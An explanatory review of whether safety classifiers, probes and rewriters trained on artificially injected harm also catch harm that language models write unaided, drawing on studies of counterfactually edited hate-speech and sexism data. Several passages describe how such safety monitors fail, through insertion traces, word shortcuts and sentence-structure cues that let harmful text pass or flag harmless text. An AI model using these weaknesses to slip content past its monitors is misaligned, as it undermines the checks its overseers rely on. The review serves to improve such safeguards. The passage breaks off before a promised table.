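# Training safety models on injected harm: does it transfer to the harm that language models produce?

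## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that deploy language models often add separate safety models, which block or repair harmful text before a user reads it. A safety model learns from examples of harm. Real examples are scarce and expensive to label, so developers often make their own by inserting a harmful word or sentence into a harmless text. It is uncertain whether safety models that learn from such injected harm also work on the harm that language models write unaided. Few experiments have tested this directly, and much of the evidence comes from related research on hate speech, detoxification and software bugs.

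Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lead a new team. The answer recommends regular one-to-one meetings, clear goals and quick feedback, but it also contains a sentence, inserted by a developer, saying that women are too emotional to lead under pressure. Without that sentence, the answer would be fine. Now suppose a woman asks another chatbot the same question. The whole answer is slanted, advising her to be approachable, smooth over conflict, let others present the results and keep her hours manageable. Each tip could appear in a respectable handbook, so removing any one sentence would not fix the answer. Will a safety model trained on thousands of answers with an inserted sexist sentence also catch an answer that is slanted throughout?

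The slanted answer is invented but realistic. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, varying the candidate's gender while holding qualifications constant. In the 6,000 open-ended requests, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the other 80,000, where only a first name and pronouns indicated gender, all four models recommended lower target salaries for women, by $1,594 to $15,915. Nobody planted these differences. Born and colleagues describe the recommendations as "individually plausible yet systematically different". The harm is therefore subtle, and part of it lies in the difference between answers. A woman reading her own advice cannot see what an otherwise identical man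 received, and neither can a safety model that reads one answer at a time.

### What safety models take in and give out

A *classifier* takes in a text and labels the text or parts of it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a recent example, Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard receives a written safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation so far. It returns a verdict (safe, unsafe or controversial), the category of harm and, when it is judging an answer, whether the answer was a refusal.

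Some classifiers check the user's prompt and can block it before the language model writes anything. Others check the finished answer before release, as a second safeguard in addition to the model's own safety training. A classifier can also check the answer as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a defence against prompts built to get round safety training, predicts afresh at every token whether the full answer will be harmful. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, instead of the text itself.

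A *rewriter* takes a harmful text and returns a harmless version that keeps the rest of the content, whereas a classifier can only pass or block the text. In *AEGIS* (2026), a detector marks the harmful spans in a sentence. A language model then receives the marked sentence and writes a non-toxic version, which it revises over several rounds while trying to keep the meaning. That model had no extra training for the task. Other rewriters learn from pairs of harmful and clean sentences, which developers can make by adding harm to clean sentences.

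The main reason to repair a text instead of blocking it is to avoid wasting the good parts. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct, useful code but includes one offensive comment. Blocking the whole answer would be a poor response. Injected harm most closely resembles this kind of fault, where a small part of an otherwise good text is bad.

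### Why natural harm is scarce

Models with safety training mostly refuse harmful requests, so it is hard to collect samples of their harmful answers. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. Just over half of the prompts were labelled malicious. Of the 41,944 answers, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. The Qwen Team had the same problem when collecting training data, so it used base models, which have not yet had safety training, to write the unsafe answers.

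The shortage can bias a training set as well as shrink it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reproduced a probe whose training data paired harmful requests that a model had refused with harmless requests that it had answered. Such a probe may learn to recognise refusal instead of harm. Adding harmful requests that the model answered could help, but the models answered so few that in 14 of 15 cases at least 95% of the harmful examples were still refusals.

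Harm in reply to a benign prompt, as in the leadership example, is rarer still in the available data. The dataset assembled for *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,837 harmful answers, but only 160 were replies to benign prompts, which gives a developer few examples of this kind of harm to train on. That count reflects how the answers were collected more than how often such harm occurs in use, since many came from a model with its refusals removed, answering prompts that included jailbreak attempts.

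Someone also has to label the collected text. Four researchers annotated *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of roughly 10,000 items from real conversations with a chatbot, and found 7.22% toxic, so most of their effort went on harmless text. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, two annotators read the same 1,050 answers, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. A language model labelled the rest of that corpus.

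The work can be distressing too. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% of them. Moderators who encountered distressing material daily reported more distress than those who encountered it less often. A one-time survey cannot prove that the material caused the distress, and these moderators were not labelling chatbot answers. People who provoke language models into harmful output and document it do work closer to that labelling. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, collect their reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Pendse and colleagues suggest that playing the malicious user adds a strain that moderators, who mostly observe, do not face.

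Chatbot companies hold large logs in which natural harm must occur, but those logs are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) name privacy as one reason even the companies have found their users' data hard to analyse. Their system, *Clio*, uses AI models to summarise conversations so that staff need not read them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, applied the same approach to a sample of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and no human reviewed the raw transcripts. This protects users but gives outsiders no labelled examples to train on. Some chatbot logs are public, however, such as *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

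Inserting harm avoids most of these obstacles. Developers can start from harmless answers, which are plentiful, and they don't need access to private logs. They also know the label and the exact position of the harm without needing an annotator to find it. The drawback is that they also decide what harm looks like.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of training data

*Injected harm* is harmful content that a person or program has added to a benign text, called the *host text*. In the leadership example, the advice on meetings and feedback is the host text, and the remark about women is the injected harm. Any method of insertion may leave an *insertion trace*, a break in style, topic or vocabulary that shows the text was edited.

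*Natural harm* is harmful content that a model or a person produced when writing the original text, rather than inserted later. The harmful answers that Mishra and colleagues collected are natural because nobody altered them afterwards, even though many of the prompts were attempts to provoke them.

In a *fully synthetic example*, a model writes the whole text in response to a request for something harmful or harmless, so there is no host text and no point where an insertion begins. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses training data of this kind. A model without the usual refusals wrote the queries and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. However, a model asked to write harmful text may still write differently from one that produces it without being asked.

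A small piece of evidence suggests that synthetic harmful text can replace real harmful text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used synthetic data because it lacked real harmful data in enough categories, and it checked the substitution. Language models reworded 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan. An automated moderation tool still rated 184 as harmful, and the study's tests found no significant difference between those and the originals. But a reworded post keeps what its human author chose to say. The study was about how models handle harmful input, and it did not train a classifier on the reworded posts to see whether the classifier would recognise the originals.

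*Implicit harm* is harm that a text conveys without openly offensive or dangerous wording. *Contextual harm* depends on who is asking, what came before or how the text will be used. The slanted leadership answer is implicit harm, and the negotiation advice is both implicit and contextual. Asking about parental leave is good advice for someone who wants it, but giving that advice more readily because of a first name is a problem. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label covers content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on the policy in force. The Qwen Team had few such cases even in a dataset of 1.19 million items, and it found more by training one strict and one permissive classifier and marking the texts on which they disagreed. This is a sensible way to find borderline texts, but it will miss harm that neither classifier detects.

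*Prevalence* is the share of texts, or of a text's content, that is harmful. Li and colleagues had a language model label every sentence in their dataset. In the harmful answers to harmful prompts, which averaged about 21 sentences, it labeled 46% of the sentences harmful. One harmful sentence inserted into a text of that length would make up less than 5% of the text.

Differences like this are called *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shift can also occur without insertion. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of public chatbot conversations, two widely used toxicity detectors disagreed in ways that depended on whether a user or a chatbot had written the text, probably because one detector suits users' style and the other suits assistants'.

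One way to reduce the shift is to train on *on-policy* data, which is text sampled from the model that the safety model will monitor or correct. The term comes from reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses it for training on a model's own samples, in contrast to off-policy training, where the model imitates text from another source. Injected harm is off-policy even when the monitored model wrote the host text, because that model did not write the harmful part. The source may matter a good deal, because models fail on different prompts. Mishra and colleagues tested seven models and found 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one of them. Only 18 of those prompts drew a harmful answer from all seven.

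A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection with harm. It can be an insertion trace, or a harmless word that often appears in harmful training examples. The Qwen Team worried that its classifier would learn to treat "make" as a sign of harm, so it paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This is close to *counterfactually augmented data*, training pairs in which a small edit to a text reverses its correct label.

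### Counting right and wrong answers

Mishra and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, on answers from their seven models and tested it on 6,998 answers by the same models to prompts that were not in its training data. The harm was natural in both the training and test answers. The counts below follow from the rates they report and are enough to explain the usual measures.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
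|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 218 | 31 | 249 |
| Harmless answers | 73 | 6,676 | 6,749 |
| Total | 291 | 6,707 | 6,998 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful: 218 of 291, or 0.749. *Recall* is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags: 218 of 249, or 0.876. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake: 73 of 6,749, or about 1.1%. *F1* combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

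F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.807

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.5% here. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 96.4%, so accuracy is a weak measure of performance when harm is rare. The false positive rate can also make a classifier look better than it is. Here it is only 1.1%, but a quarter of the flags are wrong.

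These figures all depend on a threshold. A classifier normally gives each text a score, and the threshold is the score at which a text counts as harmful. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing one. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores prevalence, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and poor precision. Mishra and colleagues preferred *AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, which was about 0.036 in their test, and their trained classifier reached 0.885.

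The threshold matters particularly for transfer. A classifier trained on injected harm might still rank natural harm above harmless text, and so have a fairly high AUROC. But it would miss most of the natural harm in use if nearly all of that harm scored below the threshold that worked on the injected examples.

### Detection, rewriting and self-correction

The question of transfer differs for each type of safety model. For a classifier trained on injected harm, the question is whether recall stays high on natural harm at a tolerable false positive rate. The classifier only has to score the slanted leadership answer higher than a fair one, without identifying the slant.

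A rewriter must also remove the harm and keep the useful content, so a test of transfer must check its output for both. If its training pairs were made by inserting harm into clean sentences, every harmful sentence had a clean original, and the task was to recover it. Natural harm may have no such original. Removing the sexist sentence from the first leadership answer restores good advice, but the slanted answer needs different advice, which a rewriter trained only to remove things has not learned to write.

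In self-correction, the language model that writes an answer also checks it for harm. Sel and colleagues trained models to emit a special marker after a harmful passage, repeat the passage and then write a replacement. In the test set they built, however, they supplied the opening of each answer, including the start of a toxic segment, and the model had to continue from there. It is not yet known whether a model that learns to retract harmful text it was given will also retract a harmful sentence it chose itself, since the tendencies that produced the sentence also affect how the model judges it.

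## How harm is injected and how the result differs from natural harm

It is easy to plant one sexist remark in a good answer by hand. A developer who needs thousands of such answers automates the work, usually with a language model, in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a host text, such as a sound answer on how to lead a new team.
2. Choose the type of harm and how severe it should be. "Sexist" could mean a slur or a mild generalisation about temperament.
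3. Choose a position, for instance after the third piece of advice.
4. Insert a harmful sentence there, or rewrite an existing sentence so that it becomes harmful.
5. Smooth the joins. If the next sentence begins "This also builds trust", it now refers to the wrong thing and needs a new opening.
6. Record where the harmful span starts and ends, and what type of harm it is. A classifier trains on this record.
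7. Keep the original text. It serves as a harmless example for a classifier and as the clean target for a rewriter.

Developers would be wise to check the labels, because a model does not always write the harm they ask for. Some of the reworded forum posts in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* no longer counted as harmful.

Sel and colleagues combined several of the steps in building the training data for their self-correcting models. They gave Google's language model Gemma 2 27B a few examples and had it write 128,000 questions with answers that start well and then turn harmful. The harm could appear anywhere in an answer, and more than once. The model also wrote a safe replacement for each harmful segment, and each segment had a tag for the policy it broke. Since one model wrote both the benign and the harmful parts, the transitions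 between them are probably smoother than those around a pasted sentence. But there is no original text to recover, because the "clean" version is a repair of an answer that was harmful from the start. The data therefore falls somewhere between injection and fully synthetic examples.

### Variants of the procedure

The simplest variant changes or adds single words. Developers often use it in reverse, turning a harmful text into a harmless one. For *SafeSwitch* (2025), which trains probes to recognise unsafe requests, GPT-4 replaced the harm-related words in each unsafe prompt with other words of the same part of speech and kept the sentence structure. The edited text in each pair is the artificial one, so removing harm makes the harmless text artificial instead of the harmful text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "How to make a bomb" becomes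 "How to make a bread". The grammatical error occurs only in the harmless version, so a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

A language model can also rewrite a whole neutral sentence as a toxic one. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, did this with models whose refusals they had disabled. They prompted the models to use toxic language, with profanity if possible, and to keep as much of the original meaning as possible. Some of the neutral sentences came from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with neutral versions. The other source texts were negative film reviews, and Pletenev and colleagues concluded that adding toxicity to text that was already negative often distorted its meaning. A rewriter trained on such pairs may learn to change the meaning as well as the harm.

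Inserting whole sentences leaves the host text intact, as in the leadership answer with the remark about women. This variant suits long texts and gives an exact record of where the harm is. It is also the most likely to produce a sentence unrelated to the ones around it, because a developer can take harmful sentences from a prepared set without reading the host text.

People can make the edits themselves, changing as little as possible while reversing the correct label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, used three collections of paired original and edited texts, on sentiment, sexism and hate speech. In one pair, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". The hate-speech editors worked in both directions and produced 5,096 hateful training texts and 5,852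 harmless ones. The sexism editors only removed sexism, so their collection contains no injected harm. A language model can make similar edits. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for safety classifiers, used a prompt for minimal changes that keep the dangerous subject but switch the purpose to something like education or defence. The harmless text still contains the alarming words, so they are less useful to a classifier as a shortcut.

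To train a model to stop itself, developers often begin the training response with harmful text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) starts with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. It keeps the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer and attaches the refusal to them. Half the time *k* is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training rewards only the refusal, so the model practises recovering from a harmful opening without practising writing one. The paper describes the spliced text as "not even coherent in natural language" and treats it as a deliberate outlier. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses much the same construction. The abrupt break is intentional because it is the behaviour the model should learn. However, any harm starts at the first word, so the data contains no answer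 that goes wrong halfway through.

### How injected text differs from natural harm

The most obvious difference is that insertion leaves traces. A pasted sentence may be more formal than the text around it, or separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. Smoothing the joins with a language model makes the text read better but may leave a subtler trace, since the smoothed passages share that model's style. Paraphrasing avoids joins, but it can give the two classes different authors. In the ParaDetox experiments, a model wrote the toxic sentences but not the neutral ones. Researchers who insert bugs into software similarly worry that a classifier will learn whether someone tampered with the code instead of whether it works.

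Injected harm also tends to stay within one span, while natural harm sometimes has no clear boundaries. In SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition, systems had to mark the words that made online comments toxic. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one of the entries, notes that 485 of the 7,939 training comments, about 6%, had no marked span, although all came from a pool that people had found toxic. One such comment calls its targets "silver spoon parasites". Annotators may just have disagreed about which words to mark, so the 6% is only a rough estimate of how often harm has no clear boundaries. Chatbot answers are usually longer than comments, which leaves more room for harm that runs through the whole text, like the slant in the second leadership answer.

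The vocabulary of injected harm is often narrow. The models that Pletenev and colleagues used relied heavily on a few insults. Human edits can be narrow too, and 79% of the sexism edits that Sen and colleagues examined involved a gender word. A classifier could do well on such edits by detecting little more than gender words, but it would then be poor at detecting condescension that never mentions gender.

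Inserted harm may also be unrelated to the text around it. The planted remark about women is no more relevant to an answer about leadership than to one about pensions, whereas the slanted answer is about leadership throughout. A classifier trained on insertions could succeed by detecting off-topic sentences, but it would then also flag harmless digressions.

Finally, harmful texts are usually far too common in injected data. If a developer keeps every original alongside its injected version, half of the texts are harmful. On such a dataset, a classifier that flags 95% of harmful texts and 2% of harmless ones has a precision of 98%. At the 3.66% prevalence that Mishra and colleagues found in model answers, its precision would be 64%, even if the harm were just as easy to recognise.

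Adding harmless texts would correct the proportions, but it matters which ones are added. *HateDay* (2024), which tested hate-speech classifiers on a representative sample of one day's Twitter posts, found that the usual academic test sets greatly overestimate performance. A major reason was that many posts were offensive but not hateful, and the classifiers gave these some of their highest scores. Pairs of clean and injected text probably contain few such near misses, because the clean text is usually plainly harmless.

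The variants have these problems to different degrees. The table leaves out prevalence, which the developer can set for any variant. Most entries are inferred from how each method works rather than measured.

| Variant | Insertion trace | Harm in one span | Narrow vocabulary | Harm unrelated to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping or adding words | Sometimes, as odd word choices | Yes | Likely if the words come from a list | Rarely |
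| Paraphrasing a neutral sentence | No joins, but a model's style throughout | Not always | Yes | Rarely |
| Inserting whole sentences | Yes, at the joins | Yes | Likely if a model writes them | Often |
| Minimal human edits | Slight | Usually | Somewhat, as editors repeat themselves | Rarely |
| Harmful opening, then a refusal | Yes, on purpose | Yes, always at the start | Depends on the source of the harmful answers | No |

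These problems are not inevitable. The reworded posts in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* gave results much like the originals, although rewording real harm is easier than inventing harm for a harmless text.

### What theory says about the shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is:

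target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The *source* is the kind of data the classifier was trained on, here host texts with and without injected harm. The *target* is the data it classifies in use, which contains natural harm. *Source error* is the share of source texts the classifier mislabels, which a developer can measure with an ordinary test set.

The *divergence* measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree with each other can differ between the source and the target. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of classifiers that the training method could have produced. A large gap might mean that two classifiers agree on nearly every injected example but often disagree about natural harm, so the injected data gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

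Estimating the divergence requires only unlabeled texts of both kinds. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, this estimate correlated well with the errors of classifiers trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of another.

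The last term, λ (lambda), is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the given type could achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both. λ is probably large for the negotiation advice in the study by Born and colleagues, since a classifier that reads one answer at a time would make many errors on it however it was trained.

The inequality is a useful warning that low error on injected tests guarantees little if the divergence or λ is large. But it cannot predict the error on natural harm, because it gives only an upper bound, and the divergence is calculated from the worst pair of possible classifiers, which may not include the developer's. Estimating λ requires labelled natural harm, and a developer with plenty of that would have less need for injection. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for their reviews, but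 for two product types the divergence alone was still well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing.

Later work made such limits more practical, though not for this problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four of them for neural networks on two image tasks, recognising digits and reading X-rays. All four were initially vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error rate above 100%. Using part of the training data to tighten the calculation brought some of them down to informative values. However, the tasks met a condition called overlap, which requires that any input that can occur in the target also has some chance of occurring in the source. Injection probably doesn't meet this condition, since adding a harmful sentence to a good answer will hardly ever produce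 an answer that is slanted throughout.

### Shortcuts

The bound describes how far performance could fall. Research on shortcuts offers a reason why it falls. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned location instead of shape. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. It predicted pneumonia fairly well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, but that accuracy did not carry over to new hospitals.

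An insertion trace can work in the same way. Suppose a trace occurs in 95% of texts with injected harm, 5% of texts with natural harm and 2% of benign texts, and a classifier flags every text that contains it. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags and the share of benign texts that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Test on injected harm | Test on natural harm |
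|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless texts let through | 98% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.5% | 51.5% |

The classifier performs very well in tests on injected harm but is nearly useless on natural harm. A larger test set made with the same injection procedure would not reveal this problem.

The example also shows that the bound can equal a classifier's true error or far exceed it. Suppose that half the texts are harmful and that training can produce only two classifiers, the trace rule and a perfect one. The trace rule is wrong on 3.5% of the injected test and 48.5% of the natural one. The perfect classifier is never wrong, so λ is zero. The two disagree exactly where the trace rule is wrong, so half the divergence is the difference between those rates, 45 percentage points. The bound for the trace rule is 3.5% + 45% = 48.5%, which is its true error. For the perfect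 classifier the bound is 45%, although its true error is zero. A developer who looked only at the bound would think the two almost equally risky.

Real classifiers are unlikely to depend on a single trace, since an inserted slur is easy to learn too. But Wang and colleagues found probes that relied heavily on features unrelated to harm, even though nobody had inserted anything into the training data. The probes were trained on harmful requests from published safety benchmarks and harmless requests from general instruction datasets. Their accuracy on new requests from the same datasets was above 98%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the harmful requests while keeping the grammar. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these now harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%, so they had evidently relied heavily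 on sentence structure. Individual words also mattered, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

### How paired data can help

The harmful and harmless requests in that experiment came from different datasets, so they differed in phrasing as well as in harm. Paired data remedies this because an injected text and its original have the same topic and nearly the same style, so a classifier cannot separate them by topic or style alone. *SafeSwitch* made harmless counterparts of its unsafe prompts for this reason.

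There is some evidence that pairs help with natural harm. Sen and colleagues replaced part of their training data with minimally edited texts and kept the total size the same. The resulting classifiers did worse on natural texts from the original collections but better on natural texts from other collections. For sexism, F1 averaged over the two classes rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on an outside collection, and the classifiers relied less on features unrelated to sexism. However, the edits removed sexism instead of adding it, so every sexist training example was still natural.

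Paired examples neutralise only the clues that both halves share. Anything that differs between the halves, including any trace of the insertion, becomes a better clue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Competency Problems* when small edits remove misleading correlations between words and labels. They advise that edits should change the correct label about half the time, though their derivation rests on independence assumptions they call unrealistic. Results from two existing datasets fit this advice. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and most of the misleading correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations remained.

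Injection resembles the film reviews because every insertion turns a harmless text into a harmful one. The obvious fix is to insert harmless sentences into benign texts by the same method. If every benign text in the worked example received one, the trace would occur in about 95% of both classes, and the trace rule would do no better than guessing.

A classifier trained on injected harm may also learn to detect only some kinds of harm. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) showed that training on edited examples can teach a model to ignore useful features that the editors never changed. The experiments used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on pairs in which the edit only inserted words or short phrases scored 79.3% on tests with the same kind of edit, but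 67.8% on tests in which editors had replaced words. A model trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 75.2% on the replacement tests, so training on insertions had made performance on them worse. These figures can't be applied to harm detection, but the mechanism is relevant. If every harmful text differs from its original by one rude sentence, those differences don't teach a classifier to detect slant, omission or bad advice.

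Removing a shortcut may not be enough to make a model learn the right feature. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) simulated adding counterexamples to a shortcut to the training data. The models improved on cases that resembled the counterexamples. But with fewer than 100,000 counterexamples, they still failed on examples that contained only the feature they should have learned, and the counterexamples seemed to help less when that feature was harder to extract. Slanted advice is probably harder to extract than a rude sentence, so a classifier could stop relying on insertion traces and still miss the advice.

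## Classifiers trained on minimally edited text

The closest controlled test of edited training data for harm classifiers comes from research on sexism and hate speech. Between 2021 and 2023, Indira Sen and several co-authors published three studies of classifiers trained on counterfactually augmented data, which contains pairs of texts where a small edit reverses the correct label. They compared these classifiers with others trained only on unedited texts, and tested both on unedited texts.

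The models in these studies are now outdated. The main classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, small *encoder* models that process text but do not generate it. RoBERTa has 125 million parameters, while the smallest version of Qwen3Guard has 600 million. Most of the text also came from social media instead of chatbots. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current safety model can do, but the comparison between edited and unedited training data is still useful because little else differed between the classifiers.

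### The direction of the edits

Crowdworkers edited the sexism texts and only removed sexism. Expert annotators edited the hate-speech texts, removing hate from some and adding it to others. In one pair, they made "Lets talk about the antithesis of hard work: immigrants" harmless by replacing "immigrants" with "my brother". They added hate to nearly half of the texts they edited, so only the hate-speech results bear directly on injected harm. Even the unedited hate-speech texts were written by annotators for a benchmark rather than taken from ordinary posts.

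In the 2021 study by Sen and colleagues, half of the hate-speech training texts were originals and half were edited. The sexism training texts were half original sexist texts, a quarter original harmless texts and a quarter harmless texts made by editing sexist ones. The in-domain tests used unedited texts from the same collections as the training data. The out-of-domain tests used posts from other collections, in which the harm was natural. The table gives F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, for BERT and for a logistic regression classifier that weighs only individual words.

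| Classifier and task | In-domain, originals only | In-domain, with edits | Out-of-domain, originals only | Out-of-domain, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| BERT, hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Word weights, sexism | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Word weights, hate speech | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

In every row, the classifiers did worse on familiar text and better on unfamiliar text, which is the trade-off described earlier. Some of the performance they lost probably came from unreliable cues. When trained only on originals, the word-weighting classifier for sexism treated "football" as one of the strongest signs of sexism, which may work within one collection but not elsewhere.

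For BERT, the gain on unfamiliar hate speech was only 0.03, and the score of the classifier trained with edits still fell from 0.93 to 0.66 when it was tested on another collection. The gain may not come from the injected harm, because the training set also contained hateful texts that editors had made harmless. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train one classifier with the edits that added hate and another with the edits that removed it.

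Sen and colleagues also replaced words in the test texts with synonyms, which should not change the label. The hate-speech BERT trained on originals dropped from 0.98 to 0.96, while the one trained with edits dropped from 0.93 to 0.85. They concluded that, overall, edits neither help nor hurt on such tests. But one would expect the larger drop if edited pairs teach a classifier to depend on particular words.

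The type of edit mattered too. Some edits change words that define the harm, such as gender words for sexism and identity words for hate speech. Others make more general changes, such as adding "not". In smaller experiments, where 10% to 20% of the training texts were edited, edits to defining words helped most with sexism, and an equal mix of both types helped most with hate speech.

### Why the edits caused false alarms

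A sexism classifier should notice gender words, but it should not flag every text that contains one. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested classifiers trained on the same data for this mistake. One test used the out-of-domain posts that mention gender or identity groups, some harmful and some harmless. The other used HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short texts that researchers constructed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers, so the harm in it was placed there on purpose. These are the results for BERT:

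| Test | Harmless texts flagged, originals only | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Harmful texts missed, originals only | Harmful texts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

Training with edits reduced misses in all four tests but increased false positives in three, and it more than doubled the false positive rate for sexism in real posts. Part of the change is that the classifier flagged more texts of every kind. On the sexism part of HateCheck, balanced accuracy was 55.5% without edits and 55% with them, so the classifier got no better at telling sexist texts from harmless ones. These figures are rough because that part has only 136 harmless texts. On real posts, balanced accuracy did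 improve, from 60% to 65%.

The pairs may explain why this happens. In the pair about commentating on sport, the sexist sentence differs from the harmless one only in having "Females" in place of "AI", so training increases the weight of "Females". The pair doesn't include a harmless sentence with that word. A classifier could fit hundreds of similar pairs without learning what a sentence says about women, so it may flag a woman's post about her own work as a commentator.

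This differs a little from the shortcuts in the previous section, because gender words are connected with sexism, whereas a metal token on an X-ray has nothing to do with pneumonia. The classifier is wrong to treat a word that often appears in sexist text as enough evidence of sexism on its own.

If this explanation is right, classifiers trained only on edits to the defining words should raise the most false alarms. They did on HateCheck, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, mixing in other types of edit reduced false alarms without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on real posts.

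False alarms fell only for hate speech on HateCheck, which also fits the explanation. The BERT trained on originals wrongly flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", and the one trained with edits did not. Among the hate-speech edits, 55% changed an emotional word. When an edit changes the attitude but keeps the group's name, the name appears under both labels, so the classifier has to rely on what is said about the group.

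A developer who inserts sexist remarks into chatbot answers could easily repeat the mistake. If the host texts never mention women, the word "women" predicts harm in the training data, and the classifier may flag good advice on parental leave or discrimination. The harmless insertions suggested earlier would prevent this only if some of them also mention women, such as a sentence saying that women on the team should get the same direct feedback as men.

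### Edits by people and by language models

Careful editing takes time, so developers would prefer to have a language model do it. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared the existing human edits with three models' edits of the same training texts. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to produce varied edits of a sentence without targeting a particular label. The researchers instructed the other two models, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a smaller open model from Google, to reverse the label. For sexism, the study again used only edits that removed the harm. Using ChatGPT for all the edits and for a separate labelling experiment cost $162.

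Sen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa classifiers with each set of edits and tested them on HateCheck and on unedited posts from three other sexism collections and four other hate-speech collections. Human edits transferred best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came a fairly close second, and those by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice transferred poorly.

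The edits differed in size. The table gives the average number of words changed and the edited text's similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 means identical.

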